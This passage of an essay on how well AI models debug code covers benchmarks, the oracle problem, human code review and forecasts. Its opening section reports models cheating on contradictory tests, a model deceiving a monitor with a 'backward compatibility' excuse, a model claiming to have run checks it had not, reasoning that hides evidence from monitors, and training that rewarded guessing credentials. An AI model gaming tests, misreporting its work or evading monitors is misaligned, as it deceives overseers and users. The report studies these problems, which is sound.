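- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1% on the short exercises with contradictory tests. On the SWE-bench tasks they only cut it from 66% to 54%.
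- When GPT-5 could end the task by flagging it for a person, its rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Monitoring with another model was less reliable and caught 42 to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that matched an altered test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation.

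Developers also try to remove opportunities to cheat during training. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before grading each patch, and delete the project's change history so that the model can't look up the correct code. Models can still learn bad habits from faulty training tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the behaviour spread to other computer-use tasks. Anthropic checked all tasks of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. It reports that the finished model cheats in training at or near the lowest rate of any of its recent models.

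OpenAI penalises any cheating it detects during training. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks it had not. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, likewise gives lower rates of cheating for that model than for earlier ones. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when told not to.

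Cheating seems to be declining in the newest models, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies that trained them. Cheating may also be getting harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, one of the main things monitors check.

### The overall pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models from different years even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, from the formula

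```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))
```

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, with medium reasoning effort, at 150.

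Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above that trend, and its lead over GPT-5 was larger than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The time horizons that METR measures have also grown faster recently.

The index does not measure debugging separately. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains, so a single number works as a summary. A rising index is therefore a reasonable sign that debugging has improved too, but it can't show by how much, or at which stage. On DDBench, for example, models with similar SWE-bench Verified scores differed widely on the hardest bugs.

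## Whether the remaining gap will close

Models will probably match engineers soon at the parts of debugging that a computer can grade, such as repairing a bug that comes with a good test. Noticing that a program does something nobody wanted is likely to take longer, because the code often lacks the necessary information. The argument that models will catch up at every stage has four premises:

1. Models improve quickly at any task where a computer can check success.
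2. More computing power and training will continue that improvement.
3. The stages at which models are weak, such as noticing wrong behaviour, can also be made checkable.
4. Engineers have no advantage that models cannot acquire.

Fast progress on checkable tasks would, by itself, only make models better at what they already practise. A maintainer knows at a glance that a sidebar shouldn't be empty. Predicting that models will also match this ability assumes that someone can build a check for such failures and that models can acquire the maintainer's knowledge.

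### Fast progress wherever a computer can check the answer

Mathematics shows how fast AI models can improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one of them took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. Models' scores on repairing reported bugs have also risen steeply since 2023.

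Programs are harder to check than proofs. A proof checker goes through every step, so a proof that passes is correct, whereas a patch can pass its tests without fixing the bug. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Training a model to pass tests improves its debugging only to the extent that the tests catch incorrect fixes.

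Developers can respond by strengthening the tests or, where the requirements are precise enough, by requiring a proof that the code meets them. Much of the progress so far is also real. The maintainers in METR's study would have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and in 2023 hardly any AI patches passed.

A task can also be easy to check but hard for agents. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated thousands of artificial programming tasks and made them gradually larger. Six agents stayed close to perfect on most of them, because they could write a short script or search command that worked on programs of any length. Models without tools did worse as the programs grew.

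The researchers then designed a task that is hard to solve with a script. The agent receives two blocks of code that calculate almost the same things. The variable names, the order of the lines and the way each formula is written all differ, so one block might contain `3 * a` where the other has `x + x + x`. The agent has to move all the equivalent code into a shared block and leave only the real differences behind. Accuracy fell sharply as the blocks grew from 5 lines to 200. The agents kept the program working in more than 90% of cases, but they left too much code unmerged because they couldn't find the few lines that really differed.

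Finding one line that behaves differently from its neighbours is close to fault localisation. Because a computer grades the answers, AI companies could generate as many training examples as they liked. If models trained on such tasks still failed at 200 lines, that would be good evidence that a reliable check isn't enough to close the gap. The agents in the experiment, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest, and nobody had trained them for this task.

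### Whether more computing power will keep helping

The best recent evidence of continued improvement comes from code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An agent reviews each change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if one of its top five comments identifies the bug. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 71.9%.

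Spending more on the same model helps less. Raising one model's reasoning effort increased its score from 36% to 57% but multiplied its cost by 23, a gain of less than five points per doubling of cost. Having several agents work together improved performance by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. A prompt that encouraged the agent to explore the code more improved performance by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by only 10%. Most of the hope of closing the gap therefore lies in training better models.

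Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that training will improve as explosively as some people expect. Such improvement would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, make much better use of a fixed stock of chips and data, and so produce even better AI researchers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of such a loop within three years at 10 to 20%, citing too little evidence that it would last long.

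Patel considers the feedback loop likely and points to signs that it has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. The disagreement is about how fast debugging will improve, since it can keep improving without a feedback loop as long as companies keep adding chips and training tasks. But self-play leveled off when the supply of new codebases ran out, so improvement needs new material as well as computing power.

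### The invoice rule that only the finance team knows

Suppose a company charges 20% tax, and one of its invoices lists 1,000 small items at €1.02 each. The tax on a single item is €0.204, so the program has to round somewhere. It could do so in two ways:

```
tax = sum(round(0.20 * price, 2) for price in prices)   # round every item
tax = round(0.20 * sum(prices), 2)                      # round the total
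```

The first version rounds the tax on each item to €0.20 and charges €200.00 in all. The second rounds only the total and charges €204.00. Both run without errors, and both methods are in common use. At this company, the finance team agreed with the tax office years ago to round only the total, but nobody wrote it down. The program rounds every item, so it has a bug.

If a second company has exactly the same program, but its finance team agreed to round every item, the program is correct there. Anyone who sees only the code has to give the same verdict on both programs, and will be wrong about one of them. This is an example of the oracle problem. A more intelligent reader would face it too, so more computing power can't solve it.

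Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources that can give a verdict its authority. Only one of them settles this case.

| Source of the verdict | What it contributes here |
|---|---|
| The current code and its tests | They treat €200.00 as correct |
| An earlier version | It shows whether the method changed, but not which method is right |
| A separate program | It may give a different total, but either program could be wrong |
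| Crashes and malformed output | There are none |
| The model's general knowledge | Both methods are common |
| A written specification | The company has none for rounding |
| A person | The finance team knows the rule |

The problem also affects training, because rewarding a model for finding a bug requires judging whether the bug is real. Developers could train models on records of bugs that people eventually noticed and fixed, but those records are incomplete. In PROBE, maintainers had fixed only about 8% of the valid bugs that agents reported. A reward based on past fixes would therefore count most valid reports as false alarms.

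However, the oracle problem puts anyone without the information at a disadvantage, whether person or machine. An engineer who had just joined the company and seen only the code would know no more than the model does. An agent can get the information by asking the finance team, which takes a minute, or by reading the company's records. If the finance team has corrected 40 invoices by hand and every corrected total matches the second formula, the agent can work out the rule without asking.

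However, asking helps only if the agent suspects something. A large program contains thousands of choices like this one. If an agent asked about 2,000 of them and each answer took two minutes, the finance team would spend 67 hours replying. A good engineer asks about the few that look risky. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That reply is strong for repairing bugs, where someone else has already posed the problem, but weaker for finding unreported ones, where much of the work is choosing what to question.

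Agents do very badly in one area where no automatic check exists. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to instruction files, the plain-language notes that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,962 concerns about these changes, for example that a rule was false, out of date or unnecessary. Three agents with access to the whole codebase raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. AI reviewers commented mostly on other things. About 19% of their concerns were about surface structure, compared with 3% of the concerns people raised.

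Those percentages probably understate the agents' ability. The agents had no web access, which they would need to check some facts, and the review tools were built for code. A second human reviewer might also have raised different concerns from the first, and the study does not measure how often human reviewers raise the same concerns. Still, the percentages differ greatly from the 71.9% on CRBugBench.

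Cindy Wu made a more general objection in November 2026, which Dwarkesh Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Wu argues that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning fuzzy goals into measures that models can't game. Wu was writing about AI research, but debugging also involves fuzzy goals, such as noticing when a program does something its users don't want.

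Patel replies that AI research already has objective measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and that general improvements carry over to many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for images. By the same reasoning, models could get better at noticing bugs without a specific measure of that skill. The five-month rise on CRBugBench fits this, since the agents had to notice the bugs themselves. But performance was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 tasks from a large company's private code, partly because more of those bugs could be confirmed only with knowledge of the project. The premise seems sound when the rule that the code breaks is written down or can be inferred, but doubtful when nobody thinks to mention the rule.

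### What programmers know that documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the code and its documents are secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change it. At the company with the invoices, that person would know that the rounding follows an agreement with the tax office.

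One of Naur's two cases is about debugging at a company that produced industrial monitoring systems, each with about 200,000 lines of code. The company's fault-finders had worked on the systems for years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran the systems at customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

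In the other case, a team extended a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that another team had written. The second team had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and the original team's advice. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored features that the documents described at length, and would have ruined the design. The original team spotted these mistakes instantly. Later programmers worked without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

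Naur concluded that nobody could write the theory down, and that rebuilding it from documents alone was "strictly impossible". To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does. Naur held that rules cannot capture such resemblances, just as they cannot capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

If that is right, a model that reads only code and documents will never catch up with a long-serving maintainer. But even Naur's supporters tend to reject the claim that the theory is impossible to communicate. Jimmy Miller notes that the computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed that programming is theory building but did not accept this claim. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also argues that well-written natural language can convey the theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) reverses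 Naur's view, arguing that because agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to be outside the agents, mainly in the code, where others can inspect and run it.

The example of faces also works against Naur today, because computers now recognise faces without anyone having written down the rules. They learned from examples. Language models learn in the same general way, and may form something like a theory of the code as they work. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple statistical tests on an agent's internal activity can reveal properties of the program it is editing, and even of versions it has not written yet. This is evidence that the agent understands the code, but not that it knows about the tax office.

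The practical response is to give agents more context and a lasting memory. An agent could read all 200,000 lines of code, every old bug report and years of messages, and keep notes on what it learned. Results so far are modest. Yang and colleagues' study of instruction files cites an experiment in which such files did not significantly raise agents' success rates on repair tasks but increased costs by more than 20%. Files written by a model sometimes made results worse. On ChainSWE, keeping the conversation from one bug to the next clearly helped only one of seven models.

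These notes and histories were short, so they hardly test the idea. Naur thought newcomers acquire the theory by working closely with people who already have it. An agent with a lasting memory could do the same by working under the maintainers and reading their discussions for two years. If it then diagnosed faults no better than a fresh copy of the same model, Naur's view would look much stronger. Only a few people on any one project have the advantage Naur described, so it is no reason to expect typical engineers to stay ahead on code they don't know.

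### Whether agents can replace human code review

People now disagree about whether human code review is still worthwhile. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues that it is not. Monperrus contends that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes more cheaply than colleagues, who spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review at large organisations. He considers having agents write code and people review it a dead end, because the queue of unread changes grows and reviewers start approving whatever looks right. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

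The paper contains no new experiment. Part of its evidence is that agents resolve most SWE-bench tasks, but those tasks begin with a bug report, whereas a reviewer has to notice the bug without one. CRBugBench, published four months later, is more relevant. Human reviewers caught half of its 1,000 bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half only afterwards.

| Reviewer | Caught by people before merging (%) | Found only after merging (%) | All bugs (%) |
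|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 71.9 |
| Both | 100 | 64.2 | 82.1 |

Opus 5 catches most of the bugs that got past people, which supports Monperrus. The table doesn't show that the model is the better reviewer, because people's scores are 100% and 0% by construction. Opus 5 also misses 20.4% of the bugs that people catch, so a project without human reviewers would miss those too. If people catch a share *h* of all bugs, adding human review to the model's raises the share caught by 0.204 × *h*, which is ten percentage points when people catch half of the bugs and four when they catch a fifth. Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how much harm those extra bugs would do and how long the review takes.

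The calculation assumes that people read just as carefully when an agent has already commented, but they may not. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues. The developers found more of these but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

Monperrus acknowledges that models can miss defects and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change is accepted. That would help less where the agents miss the same defects. Monperrus would also reserve for people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The invoice rule is such a requirement, but an agent will approve the change unless whoever sorts the changes knows that a line about rounding depends on an unwritten agreement.

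Projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction from the one Monperrus recommends. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed pull requests written by agents on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. But in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Another study they cite found that reviewers became more lenient over time. From 3,100 articles and online discussions, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how a team organises the work.

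### More code and harder bugs

Models can improve while engineers' debugging work grows. Suppose a company has 100 bugs a year and its agents fix 80, which leaves 20 for engineers. Two years later the agents fix 90%, but the company writes three times as much code and has 300 bugs a year. Engineers now have 30 to fix, all of them bugs that a better model could not fix. An engineer there may think AI has not improved.

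A growing backlog would reflect workload and wouldn't show that engineers are keeping their lead over models. The gap in ability is the difference between how well models and people debug the same bugs, and harder bugs are harder for people too. Engineers could even lose ground by practising less, and there was a hint of this in the Trio experiment.

It is less clear that the bugs themselves are changing. Agents may write fewer of some kinds and more of others. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), passwords written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, but Claude Code's rate was 3.3%. The size of changes may matter more. On CRBugBench, agents were worse at catching bugs in large changes that mixed several kinds of file, so agents that review code would struggle more if other agents submitted many such changes.

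A benchmark made of old bugs can't measure these changes. To track them, researchers would have to draw a new random sample of a project's bugs each year, including bugs in AI-written code, and give the same sample to models and engineers.

### Forecasts from 2026

In the November essay, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030, which would include debugging. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, and cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Patel makes this forecast despite saying, in the reply to objections, that today's models are still worse than people at almost everything.

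Erdil accepts that AI could automate all human work but expects it to take longer, with a median date of 2040. According to Patel's summary of their discussion, Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also took part, puts it above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. They disagree mainly about the feedback loop and largely agree that models can eventually learn what engineers know.

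The last column of the table gives a result that would undercut each person's reasons.

| Who and when | Expectation | Premise at issue | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Accepts all four and relies most on progress at checkable tasks | Repair scores keep rising through 2028 while agents get no better at finding unreported bugs |
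| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation around 2040 | Doubts that training will improve explosively | AI research speeds up several times over with no increase in chips or data |
| Cindy Wu, November 2026 | No date | Doubts that fuzzy goals can easily be made checkable | A model trained on known failures notices new kinds of failure in private software |
| Martin Monperrus, June 2026 | Agents can already replace most human code review | Treats engineers' advantage as limited to a few kinds of change | Teams that drop human review release more serious bugs than similar teams that keep it |

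Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast for debugging alone. The closest is a METR researcher's forecast for software tasks in general, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026, the researcher expected the best model's 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the researcher raised the forecast to over 100 hours. By November, the reported figure was about one working week. That is near the top of the January range and well short of 100 hours, although it comes from a newer set of tasks.

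The same post gives a reason to expect slower progress on hard bugs than on other long tasks. A project that takes one person several months can usually be split among a team of agents, but debugging one failing test cannot. Time horizons could therefore pass 100 hours mainly because agents can divide up large projects, while they still cannot fix a single bug that takes an engineer a week. METR could test this by reporting a separate time horizon for bugs that one person has to follow from beginning to end.
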